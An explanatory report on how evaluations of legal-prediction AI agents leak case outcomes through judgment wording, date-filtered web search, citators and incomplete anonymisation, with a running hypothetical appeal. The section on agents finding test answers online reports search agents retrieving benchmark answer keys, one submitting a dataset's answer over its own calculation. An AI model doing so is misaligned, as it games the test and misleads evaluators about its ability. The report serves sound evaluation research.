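The case description can give away the outcome because evaluators usually take it from the judgment, and the court wrote its account of the facts after deciding who should win. An agent with no search tool and no memory of the case can still infer the result from the court's wording or choice of facts. Limiting search by date, removing identifying details and telling the agent not to cheat don't prevent this. The best remedy is to build the case file from documents filed before the decision, but researchers often can't get them.

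### How a statement of facts points to the winner

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) describes a review by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. The vast majority did not attempt real prediction, and many gave their models text from the judgment itself. Deleting the verdict removes the most obvious leak, but the remaining text isn't neutral. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) explains that a judge usually settles the facts only on reaching judgment. Until then there is only the two sides' evidence, which may conflict.

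Suppose the appeal court in Halloran had written one of two opinions about the same events:

| Signal | If the bakery wins | If Northmere wins |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | "The owner was unconscious for the first 19 days." | "Two managers ran the bakery throughout the owner's absence." |
| Emphasis | "Although notice came 17 days late, Northmere inspected the tank the next morning." | "Although the owner was ill, notice came 17 days after the deadline." |
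| Stock phrase | "Northmere failed to show that the delay did it any harm." | "The trial judge was entitled to find that the bakery could have written sooner." |

All of these sentences except the stock phrases could be true whoever won. The hardest signal to remove is the court's choice of which facts to mention. If the trial record already showed that the owner was unconscious for 19 days, that fact was public before the reference date and would pass a check on the date of each claim, even though the court's decision to mention it gives away the result.

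Removing identifying details changes "Northmere failed to show" to "the insurer failed to show", which is just as revealing. Choosing a case the agent hasn't seen doesn't help either, since a judgment published last week can be as slanted as an old one.

### Outcome cues in Employment Tribunal decisions

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson and colleagues measured how much such wording helps a model. They trained models to sort 33,158 claims from 13,253 UK Employment Tribunal judgments into wins, losses and other results. The models saw a few words describing the claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a short summary of the facts. The prompt for the summaries was meant to keep the outcome out, but at least one of two legal reviewers found that the text revealed it in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, about a quarter.

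To find the cues, the researchers used a simple model that works from three-word phrases and shows how much weight it gives each one. DeepSeek, a large language model, went through 5,000 common phrases and judged whether each gave away the result. It saw neither the outcomes nor the weights. It flagged 200 phrases, or 4%, including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". Watson and colleagues then compared four versions of the test, scored by macro F1 across the three results:

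| Text used in training | Text used in testing | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All phrases | All phrases | 0.623 |
| Only the 200 cues | Only the 200 cues | 0.561 |
| All phrases | Cues removed | 0.609 |
| Cues removed | Cues removed | 0.616 |

Given only the cues, the model beat law PhD students, who scored about 0.51 working from the full summaries. Yet a model that never saw the cues did almost as well as one that saw everything. The cues are enough for a fairly good score but not necessary, which may be because the rest of the text contains much of the same information.

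Watson and colleagues conclude that the remaining text contains genuine legal signal. It probably does, but the text still comes from the judgment. Deleting "claimant failed to" doesn't restore facts the judge left out, so the retrained model may still have been inferring the outcome from the selection of facts. The experiment can't distinguish this from the use of genuine legal signal.

Some of the 200 phrases may not be leaks. One of them, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a common wage claim, and a lawyer would know the type of claim from the start. When a law professor and a PhD candidate each checked 30 phrases, they agreed on 73% of them, and DeepSeek agreed with the professor on only 53%. An evaluator who relies on a language model to clean case files would probably delete some legitimate facts and miss some leaks.

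### When the answer is printed in the input

For *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Volodymyr Ovcharov collected decisions from the public court registries of five countries. The correct answers are labels that the registries attach to each decision, such as the type of court or the form of the document. The same label often appears in the text of the decision. For example, decisions of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, open with the court's name, and Polish judgments carry the heading "wyrok" (judgment).

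Ovcharov wrote a keyword scan that looks for the possible answers in the first 1,500 characters and returns the one it finds. It involves no language model. In six combinations of country and task, the scan beat always choosing the most common answer. For these six, Ovcharov replaced the label names with a mask and put the same questions to nine models again:

| Country and task | Scan accuracy before masking | Scan accuracy after masking | Median change for the models, in points | Largest loss, in points |
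|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, form of document | 96.5% | 51.2% | −15.6 | 47.5 |
| France, type of court | 83.9% | 33.2% | −1.1 | 6.7 |
| Poland, form of document | 66.5% | 33.2% | −8.3 | 11.6 |
| Czech Republic, form of document | 56.3% | 45.8% | −15.5 | 26.0 |
| Lithuania, type of court | 48.8% | 25.1% | −14.8 | 27.2 |
| France, form of document | 45.0% | 16.9% | −13.9 | 30.1 |

Qwen3 32B lost the most, with its accuracy on the Dutch documents falling from 99.8% to 52.3%, close to guessing between two answers. Claude Sonnet 5 never lost more than 4.2 points. Even when the text gives away the answer, a model may not depend on it. For the French court types, the scan alone got 84% right, but most models did almost as well without the names. A few of the losses occurred because some models answered with a paragraph instead of a label once the names were removed.

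The leak also hid differences between models. On the Dutch task, the best and worst models were 0.6 points apart before masking and 47.6 points apart afterwards. In two of the six combinations, a different model came first after masking. An evaluator who used the leaky version to choose a model could have chosen the wrong one.

None of these six tasks requires predicting who won. The benchmark's one outcome task uses the facts sections of French decisions, with the ruling removed. On that task, the keyword scan did no better than always choosing the most common of seven outcomes, which is right 32% of the time, and the best model reached 44.2%. Removing the ruling seems to have removed the literal answer, but a keyword scan can't detect a slanted account of the facts. The masking results are therefore little help in estimating how much input leakage raises scores when a model has to predict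 the winner.

Ovcharov checked for memorisation by comparing models' performance on 4,908 decisions dated up to 2023 and 1,099 from 2025 onwards, and found no sign of it. All nine models did slightly worse on the newer decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. Two Llama models, with knowledge cutoffs in December 2023 and August 2024, could not have seen any of the newer decisions in training. They lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, no more than models that could have seen some of them. A benchmark can therefore pass this kind of check even if its documents contain the answers.

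### Grading the argument instead of the result

A leaked result helps an agent less if the evaluator grades its argument. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina and colleagues had three senior law students grade GPT-5.4's analysis of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The students looked for the four steps that the court follows: whether the state interfered with expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. They rated each step from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the court's assessment.

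Analyses in which the model predicted the court's result had an average rating of 4.27, almost the same as the 4.20 average for those in which it didn't. This kind of grading protects against an agent that guesses the winner, or infers it from a stray phrase, and adds a thin justification, because an agent that knows the state lost must still work out why the restriction was unnecessary.

It protects much less against a leak of the court's reasoning. The model worked from the court's own account of the facts, so it started with the material the court had chosen to include. Raina and colleagues also gave it a list of the precedents cited in the court's assessment, to avoid errors from a search system. An agent that had memorized the judgment could score very well, because the students graded its analysis against that judgment.

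Grading arguments is also slow and imprecise. The students' ratings for these steps were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but most ratings were high, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. Three language models graded the same work, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' (0.16 to 0.33), so evaluators can't yet rely on a model for this grading with much confidence.

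A file taken from the judgment can also leave out information the court used. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, the court accepted that the interference had a basis in law because the parties didn't dispute it. The model hadn't received the parties' submissions, which may be why one of its analyses leaned towards finding the interference unlawful.

### Using documents filed before the decision

A document written before the ruling can't be slanted towards a result that nobody knows yet. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) tests what difference this makes. When the European Court of Human Rights asks a government to respond to a complaint, it publishes a summary of the applicant's account with questions for the government, often years before it rules. The researchers trained three types of model on these summaries and, separately, on the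 facts sections of the judgments in the same cases.

For cases decided from 2016 to 2019, the models had macro F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.92 with the facts from the judgment, and 0.58 to 0.67 with the early summaries. Length doesn't seem to explain the gap, since one model did about as well when the researchers shortened the judgment facts to the length of the summaries. For the 2020 cases, scores with the judgment facts fell to between 0.56 and 0.62, about the same as with the early summaries, and Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain why.

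In most years, then, changing the source of the facts lowered performance far more than the 0.007 drop Watson and colleagues found when they removed cue phrases before training. The courts and models differ, but the contrast suggests that deleting phrases leaves much of the leakage behind. Leakage doesn't explain the whole gap, though. The early summaries give only the applicant's side, so the models also lost the state's evidence, which a lawyer predicting the result would want to see.

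Liu and colleagues found a smaller gap in 657 Chinese civil cases. GPT-4o correctly predicted the court's ruling on a claim 55.8% of the time when given the facts the judge had found, and 50.7% of the time when given the evidence the parties had submitted. But the researchers also extracted the lists of evidence from the judgments, so leakage may have raised the lower figure too.

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 civil cases in 12 US states. After each filing, a statistical model estimated whether the case would end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement. Because settlement was a possible result, the question didn't reveal that a court had ruled. The researchers excluded the document that recorded the result and everything filed on or after its date. They also compared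 each case only with cases resolved before it began. The forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement.

Lera and colleagues obtained these records through commercial providers. Elsewhere, access depends on the court:

- **US Supreme Court.** The docket files that Zhang and colleagues gave their moot-court agents include petitions, both sides' briefs and briefs from outside groups. In June 2026, National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* reported a test in which three commercial platforms received the same materials from a case that the court had heard but not yet decided.
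- **UK Employment Tribunal.** The claim and response forms would suit a prediction test well, but they remain largely out of researchers' reach, which is why Watson and colleagues worked from judgments.
- **European Court of Human Rights.** The court publishes early summaries for only about 15% to 20% of applications, so a test built on them covers a selected group of cases.
- **Chinese civil courts.** *LegalWorld* (2026) matched 75,309 appeal judgments with the first-instance judgments in the same disputes, using a public database that holds both.

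The lower court's ruling is a natural starting point for describing an appeal. *AppellateGen* (2026), which also uses Chinese cases, treats the first-instance judgment and any new evidence as the input for the appeal decision. But if an evaluator takes the new evidence from the appeal judgment, the input leaks the outcome again. The lower court's account is also slanted. Halloran's trial judge had to justify a win for Northmere, so an agent that saw only that ruling might underrate the bakery's chances. The appeal briefs would help correct this because each side chooses the facts that suit it.

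Briefs pose a different problem because their quality may affect the prediction. *Does Lawyering Matter?* used the parties' briefs to predict summary judgments, which are rulings made without a full trial. How the briefs cited precedent predicted a win better than their style or other features of the text did. Citation patterns are legitimate evidence about who will win, but an agent could use them to predict the result without analysing the dispute.

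A clean Halloran file would contain the policy, the complaint, the trial ruling and both appeal briefs. The evaluator would have to leave out the court's current docket sheet, because it lists the ruling of 14 March. The filings also include the parties' names and the docket number, which make the case easier to look up even though the file's wording no longer gives away the result.

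## Does limiting search to an earlier date keep the outcome out?

A date limit on an ordinary search engine often fails to keep the outcome out. In a 2026 audit, date-limited searches returned a page that revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. The filter uses the date the engine recorded for a page, but the agent reads the page's current version. The audit used forecasting questions, but legal websites also add later information to old pages. Screening the text of each page works better, as does searching only copies of pages saved before the reference date, but both give the agent less to read than the live web would.

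### Choosing the reference date

An agent can sometimes find the outcome even when its search is limited to the day before the decision, the obvious reference date. On 2 May 2022, Politico published a draft of the US Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion. The court decided the case on 24 June, so an agent asked to predict the result as of 23 June could read the draft. The search filter would have worked correctly, because the draft was already public, and nothing would have leaked under Zhang and colleagues' definition, but a correct prediction would be very weak evidence of legal reasoning.

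Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with forecasting questions in *OracleProto*. They allowed searches up to the day before each question's recorded resolution date, but a race report relating to a question about Monaco was dated the last permitted day, so it fell within the limit. In law, a judge may announce a ruling in court and publish the reasons weeks later, or the parties may announce a settlement before the court closes the case. The evaluator therefore needs to find the first public sign of each result and set the reference date before it. For Dobbs, that means 1 May 2022 at the latest.

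An earlier date also removes evidence a lawyer would have had. The justices heard argument in Dobbs on 1 December 2021, so a date between then and 1 May 2022 keeps their questions available and excludes the leaked draft. Zhang and colleagues likewise set the date between oral argument and decision in their Supreme Court tests. If news of a result leaks before the argument, the evaluator has to either exclude the argument from the search or drop the case from the test.

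Evaluators can also use one date for every question. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) poses all 287 of its questions as of 1 July 2026. A shared date reveals less about when each event happened than a date set two weeks before each ruling. In a legal test, though, some appeals would be awaiting judgment on the shared date while others had barely begun, so the agent would have much more information about some cases than others.

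### What the date filter checks

The test software adds the evaluator's chosen date limit to every query. Ma and colleagues do this outside the model's control, so the agent can't change the limit. The search engine compares the limit with the date it has recorded for each page and returns the titles, excerpts and links of the pages that pass. If the agent opens a link, the software fetches the page.

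The date a search engine records for a page is only an estimate. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* that it comes from a mix of when the page was created, when the engine first indexed it and what dates appear in the text. No single date can describe a page that keeps changing. Their example is a Yahoo Finance page of past share prices, which keeps the same address and recorded date as new prices are added to its table.

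A court's docket page works much the same way. The page for the Halloran appeal might date from 2023, when the bakery filed the appeal, and now end with the ruling of 14 March 2024. A search limited to before 1 March could return the page because it existed by then, but the agent would open today's version.

The search engine also generates its excerpts at the time of the search, even when results are limited to earlier dates. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation, with results limited to January to September 2024. One result dated 14 January 2024 highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October.

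### Auditing Google and DuckDuckGo

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common such failures are, using 393 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Each question's reference date was the day it opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question, and the researchers ran them on Google with its "before:" filter and on DuckDuckGo with its date-range filter. They collected about 100 pages per question from each engine (38,879 from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo) and had usable results for 389 questions.

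About a third of the pages contained information from after the reference date (33.2% on Google and 34.5% on DuckDuckGo). Much of it was harmless, so a language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each page from 0 to 4 for how much it revealed about the answer. The table shows the share of questions with at least one page at or above each score.

| Score | What the page reveals | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
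| 0 | Nothing later, or nothing relevant to the question | – | – |
| 1 | Later information on the topic that would not help a forecaster | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | A weak hint about the answer | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | Strong evidence, or the answer to part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

A question counts if just one of about 100 pages reveals the answer, so these figures don't give the chance that an agent reads it. They are still relevant because agents see many search results. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical forecasting agent looks at 50 to 300 search excerpts per question and reads 5 to 20 pages in full. A revealing page could easily be among its results without the agent opening it.

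The figures also depend on the model used as an automated judge. Two people scored 134 pages by the same rules, checked each other's work and settled their disagreements. The model's scores matched theirs on 76.1% of the pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same score, and most mismatches were between neighbouring scores. For pages that reveal the answer, the model's F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, was 0.82.

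This check is a poor measure of how often the model flags ordinary pages by mistake. The sample included at least 19 pages at each score, so revealing pages were much more common in it than in real search results. If the model wrongly gave a 4 to one ordinary page in a thousand, at 100 pages per question it would wrongly count almost 10% of the questions with no revealing page as having one. The model may also have missed leaks in very long pages, because it read only selected passages of them.

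Pages were more likely to contain later information when the reference date was older. For dates in 2021 and 2022, between 46% and 48% of pages did. The share was 34.5% on Google and 31.4% on DuckDuckGo for 2023, and 26.6% and 27.7% for 2025. The set had no questions from 2024. Pages connected with an older date have had longer to pick up later news, so a test built on a 2021 appeal is probably more exposed to later information than one built on a 2025 appeal.

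### How much the leaked pages helped

El Lahib and colleagues then measured what leaked pages do to forecasts. They used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the knowledge cutoff of gpt-oss-120b, and gave that model different selections of the Google pages:

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
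| No later information (score 0) | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Weak hints or stronger (2 to 4) | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Strong evidence or the answer (3 and 4) | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| The answer (4 only) | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With clean pages, the model did hardly better than always answering 50% would have. With strongly leaking pages, its mean score improved from 0.242 to 0.108. In the median forecast, it gave the correct answer a probability of about 68% with clean pages and about 88% with strongly leaking ones. It did slightly worse with only the pages that revealed the answer than when it also had strong supporting evidence. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the extra pages helped it interpret the revealing ones and avoid relying on a single misread passage.

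The researchers chose these 93 questions because Google had returned at least one revealing page for each. The experiment therefore measures how much such pages help when they turn up, and the average effect across a whole test would be smaller. If leaks improved the Brier score by 0.134 on 41% of questions and had no effect on the rest, the average would improve by about 0.055, for example from 0.242 to 0.187.

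This is a rough estimate. In a real search, the model would have had to notice the leaking pages among dozens of clean ones, but pages with a score of 3 would also have helped on some of the remaining questions. The same model judged the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages in the same way both times.

### How later information gets onto old legal pages

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information gets past a date filter. All four could occur in legal research:

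| Cause | Example from the audit | What could happen with Halloran |
|---|---|---|
| Someone updates the page | A database of North Korean missile tests, first published in 2017, listed launches up to 2023 | The court adds the March ruling to a docket page from 2023 |
| Related content appears beside the text | A 2016 article had a link to news of a December 2023 missile launch | A law firm's 2022 article on late notice appears beside the headline "Appeal court revives bakery's flood claim" |
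| Something is missing | A timeline of US-Iran conflict up to 2025 mentioned no war | A 2025 list of reversed insurance rulings leaves out a case, which suggests that the appeal in that case failed |
| The page has the wrong date | A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023 | A website gives the March opinion the date on which the bakery filed its appeal |

Legal databases add another problem because they are designed to attach later information to old documents. Lawyers need to know whether a case is still good law, so services such as Westlaw and Lexis offer a citator, which tracks how later courts have treated each decision. A citator may flag a case with a warning, list the later opinions that cite it, and show its appeal history.

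In the Halloran test, the agent needs to read the trial court's ruling, which predates the reference date and is the decision the bakery is appealing. The database might display that ruling with a red flag and the words "reversed, 14 March 2024". A filter on the decision date would let both the ruling and these additions through. The test software would have to keep the ruling but remove the flag, the appeal history and any later cases in the list of citations, since those cases may also state the result.

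The evaluator should hide citator information in every test case, including those without a flag. If a trial ruling still has a clean record two years later, an agent that knows how citators work can infer that no appeal court reversed it.

### Today's search engine and yesterday's pages

The order of search results can reveal later events even when the pages themselves are old, unchanged and correctly dated. When an evaluator limits Google to pages from 2022, Google still ranks them with its current system. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. A prominent result explained the Electoral College, although the date became strongly linked with US politics only in January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally known during the pandemic.

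Paleka and colleagues treat these examples as strong hints, since outsiders can't see why Google ranked a page where it did. They don't measure how much ranking bias changes forecasts. If Halloran had become a leading case, a search on late notice might put a local report of the bakery's flood above older and more relevant cases. The agent could infer from this that the appeal changed the law. Even if the agent didn't infer this, it would find the report sooner than a lawyer searching in February 2024 would have.

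Screening pages for later information can't correct this, because the pages contain none. An evaluator can instead rank the pages with a simple method, such as counting matching words, or with an older ranking model, but Paleka and colleagues warn that this may produce much worse search results.

### Evidence from court cases

The audit of Google and DuckDuckGo did not cover legal queries, but Zhang and colleagues tested date-limited search on 100 US Supreme Court cases. By their claim-dating measure, leaked claims accounted for 32.5% of what influenced the forecasts. The figure was 11.7% when the model had no search and only a prompt instruction to respect the date.

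The average Brier score was 0.165 with search and 0.185 without it. If the searches had regularly turned up the ruling, the score with search should have been much closer to zero, so much of the late material was probably something else, such as later rulings in related cases.

The model, Qwen3.5-35B, may have remembered some of these cases, so the legal test can't show exactly how much leakage came from search. A separate test gives clearer evidence because it used 827 forecasting questions that all resolved after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The influence of leaked claims was 0.2% to 0.6% without search and 16.7% to 18.5% with date-limited search.

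### When agents find the test's answers online

Agents can also find the answer key to a test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 2% to 4% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). In one case, an agent calculated its own answer, found a different one in the dataset and submitted that instead.

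When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. The effect on overall scores was modest, partly because so few questions were affected. The true number of affected questions may be higher, since the researchers searched only for web addresses that contained "huggingface" and the name of the test.

With searches limited to before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but still well above those with no search. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from copies and discussions of the questions. But the date filter relied on page metadata and could miss pages that had none.

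Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, found higher rates in some newer agents. Their tests used BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. A keyword search flagged runs in which an agent looked for benchmark material, and a language model checked whether the retrieved text closely matched the question. The researchers then blocked sites known to host benchmarks, web addresses and queries that named them, and access to local answer files:

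| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, before and after blocking | Overall accuracy, before and after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |

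Most overall scores changed little, but the correction moved Agents-A1 from above to below Pang and colleagues' own 9B model, which scored 61.6% with the blocks in place. After blocking, the agents still answered 46% to 76% of the affected questions correctly, so they often didn't need the leaked answers.

### Blocking sites and queries

Block lists work well against benchmark leaks because copies of a test tend to appear on a few well-known sites and include the test's name. But a court decision may appear on the court's site, in several free databases, in news reports, in law firms' newsletters and in later opinions. To keep the Halloran ruling from the agent, the evaluator would have to block most legal websites, including those that hold the older late-notice cases. A shorter list would be more realistic, but the agent could still find some copies of the ruling.

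The software could instead reject any query that contains "Halloran" or the docket number. This leaves more of the web open, but the agent can still search for "bakery rooftop tank late notice". The trial ruling and early news coverage also use the name, so the evaluator would have to supply them separately. If the case file hides the parties' names, the filter could even help the agent identify them. An agent that suspects the case is Halloran could search for several bakeries and notice that the software rejects only one.

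Blocking does not affect what the model remembers. In Pang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the BrowseComp questions without searching.

### Screening every page

A second language model can also screen the search results, as in Murphy's forecasting tests. Ma and colleagues measured the effect of adding this screening to a date limit. Four models answered 300 forecasting questions without search, with a date limit alone, and with both a date limit and screening. Both search conditions drew on the same stored results. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models scored 41 to 45 without search, 72 to 73 with a date limit alone, and 56 to 61 with a date limit and screening.

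Screening lowered the scores by 13 to 16 points, more than the 11 points that separated the best and worst of 27 model configurations in Ma and colleagues' main benchmark. A comparison between two agents could therefore mean very little if one evaluator screened the search results and the other only limited the search by date.

Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop, because screening also removed some legitimate evidence. It kept only 40% to 43% of the search results and dropped, for example, old pages that mentioned future schedules. In a legal test, it might remove a February article that gives the expected date of the Halloran ruling.

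Some leaks also got through the screening. In the main benchmark, an automated check of 10,000 screened results found 137 (1.37%) that reported later events. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks among 1,000 of the results the check had passed. If an agent receives eight screened results per run and leaks are spread evenly, about one run in ten will include a leak, though the leak may not reveal the answer.

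A screening model with access to the answer can also remove legitimate evidence. Chai and colleagues' filter has this access, which helps it recognise undated pages that reveal the outcome. It lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points compared with unrestricted web search, though they did not compare it with a date limit alone. But Wang and colleagues point out that the filter also removed a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because the forecast turned out to be right. In Halloran, such a filter might delete a professor's February prediction that the bakery would win and keep another professor's prediction that Northmere would, leaving the agent with evidence that favours the wrong result.

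Wang and colleagues avoid this by hiding both the question and the answer from the screening model, which judges only whether the text was public before the reference date. The agent never sees the search engine's titles and excerpts, and the software withholds any page whose timing remains unclear. The screening model withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. When it rechecked 3,087 of them with more reasoning effort, it reached the same decision on 95.7% and found 14 leaks it had passed the first time. Comparing the model with itself can't reveal mistakes it makes both times.

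Removing an updated page can also make an agent look better than it is because, as Paleka and colleagues note, the original version may have pointed to the wrong outcome. Suppose a January article said that Northmere was almost certain to win, and an editor later added the actual result. A lawyer reading the article in February might have been misled, but the agent never sees it.

### Searching a legal database by decision date

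Published opinions usually carry a decision date and change little afterwards. An evaluator can therefore store them in a separate collection and give the agent only those decided before the reference date. This should be much more reliable than filtering web pages, provided the collection excludes anything added to the opinions later, such as citator flags, appeal history or editors' summaries. The evaluator should still check the dates, since a database may record when a case was filed or argued rather than when it was decided.

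The decision date can also be earlier than the date an opinion becomes public. Suppose a court decides a related insurance case on 27 February but keeps the opinion sealed until 10 March. A search limited to cases decided before 1 March would include the opinion, although the public could not yet read it on that date. The publication date would be the right one to use, if the database records it.

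The agent can research precedent realistically in such a collection, but it can't see news, commentary or most court filings. The agent also needs the statutes as they stood on the reference date, because a legislature's website may show only the current text. An evaluator who uses a commercial research platform may have less control over what the agent sees. National Law Review published its test of three platforms before the Supreme Court ruled, because the opinion and commentary on it might later appear in legal databases and search results.

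### Frozen snapshots

A frozen snapshot is a collection of pages captured before the reference date, so it contains no later edits and gives every agent the same material. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) supplies tens of thousands of pages for each of several hundred forecasting questions. Its results suggest that agents perform about as well with these pages as they do with the internet on questions that are still unresolved.

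Liptay and colleagues' second edition has 1,417 questions from October 2025, each with about 10,100 pages. Roughly 10% of the questions concern court cases and investigations, so the method can cover legal events. FutureSearch, the company that produced both editions, has since released a third with 2,386 questions.

However, someone has to save the pages in time. If nobody collected material on Halloran before 14 March 2024, an evaluator can't create a full snapshot now. Wang and colleagues partly get around this by using archives that others built for other purposes. Their collection for 1 July 2026 contains about 20.1 million captures of news pages and, for each of 684 Wikipedia articles, the last version before that date.

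On forecasting questions, agents using this archive alone got about four-fifths of the improvement they got from using it with screened web search. Coverage was weaker in technology, health and culture, where useful evidence is often on the websites of companies and regulators. Law may have the same problem, because a news archive is unlikely to contain many briefs or trial rulings.

Gaps in a snapshot also make failures harder to interpret. Liptay and colleagues ran their best single agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. It never favoured the correct answer on 45% of them. They could not tell whether the snapshot lacked the necessary information, the questions were too hard, or the outcomes were unlikely.

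Even when the pages are frozen, their ranking can reflect later events. The search tool for the first two editions of Bench to the Future runs a live Google search, drops every page outside the collection and keeps Google's order, so pages that became prominent because of later events can still appear near the top. Wang and colleagues rank their archive by matching words, using only word statistics from before the reference date. This removes the bias and gives the same results every time.

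A snapshot also can't remove what a newer model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, appeared to use later knowledge on the October 2025 questions. The collection is still useful for testing older models, but testing newer ones requires newer questions and newly collected pages.

### Cutting off the network

A limit on a search tool works only if the agent has no other way onto the web. Many agents can also run commands on a computer, and could use one to download the Halloran opinion directly from the court's website. The evaluator also has to block that access and disable any search tool built into the agent's software.

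*FutureSim* (2026) limits search by date for 330 forecasting questions about events between January and March 2026. Agents can write and run code but can't use web search or download commands. They can open only their own files and articles dated up to the simulated day. This prevents live retrieval, but a wrongly dated or updated article in the collection could still reveal an answer.

How much a closed environment limits the agent depends on what the evaluator puts inside it. If it holds only the case file, the agent can't do legal research, as in the closed-record benchmarks. If it also holds the trial record, the briefs and a dated collection of opinions and statutes, the agent could research the Halloran appeal much as a lawyer could have in a law library on 1 March 2024. The agent would still lack the news and commentary that the lawyer could have found online, and the test would not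 measure how well it searches the live web.

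## Does removing names and other identifying details stop recognition?

Removing names makes a case harder to recognise but doesn't reliably prevent it, because the remaining facts can be enough to identify the case. In 2023, models almost never identified people in anonymised Swiss judgments. By 2026, search agents could identify many people from interviews without names, and masking the remaining organisations and places often didn't stop them. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of current agents on court cases. Removing more detail gives better protection but also removes facts the agent needs for legal reasoning.

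### Finding identifiers and replacing them

The evaluator first has to find the identifying details. Name-finding software marks words that appear to refer to people, organisations, places, dates or sums of money. A language model can follow more specific instructions. For example, a prompt in *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026), a paper on Chinese prosecutors' decisions, tells the model to look for the names of suspects, victims, witnesses and relatives, as well as phone numbers, bank cards, licence plates and the names of private companies, shops and schools.

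Software that removes identifying details misses some of them. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses such software only to suggest deletions to its staff. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) reports that a model trained on legal text raised the share of details the court's system found from 83% to 93%, which still left 7% for a person to catch.

People don't fully agree on what to remove either. For *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), annotators hand-marked identifying details in a collection of European Court of Human Rights judgments. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023) reports that their agreement on whether a phrase identified someone directly, identified someone indirectly or could stay was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

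The evaluator then decides what to replace each detail with. Suppose the Halloran file contains this sentence: "Halloran Bakery notified Northmere Mutual 47 days after a rooftop water tank collapsed, causing $412,600 of damage."

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the names | "[Removed] notified [removed] 47 days after a rooftop water tank collapsed, causing $412,600 of damage." |
| Use a general term | "[Company] notified [company] 47 days after a rooftop water tank collapsed, causing $412,600 of damage." |
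| Use consistent labels | "Company 1 notified Company 2 47 days after a rooftop water tank collapsed, causing $412,600 of damage." |
| Invent new names | "Larkfield Bakery notified Eastmoor Mutual 47 days after a rooftop water tank collapsed, causing $412,600 of damage." |
| Use labels and generalise the facts | "Company 1 notified Company 2 more than two weeks after the deadline, following water damage that cost several hundred thousand dollars." |

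If the evaluator deletes names or replaces them with a general term, the reader soon loses track of who did what. Consistent labels keep the parties distinct, but the evaluator has to apply the same label to "Halloran", "the bakery" and "Halloran Bakery, Inc." throughout the file. Invented names read more naturally, but an agent may search for one, such as "Larkfield Bakery", and find a real company with no connection to the case.

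Some replacements preserve part of the original. In the Chinese prompt, the model keeps a person's surname and replaces the rest of the name with "Mou", adding a letter where two people share a surname. The surname is still a clue for a model that already knows the case.

### Names that are part of the law

The briefs in Halloran would cite older late-notice cases, and the agent would need their names to look them up. A program that removed every name would turn those citations into "[removed] v. [removed]".

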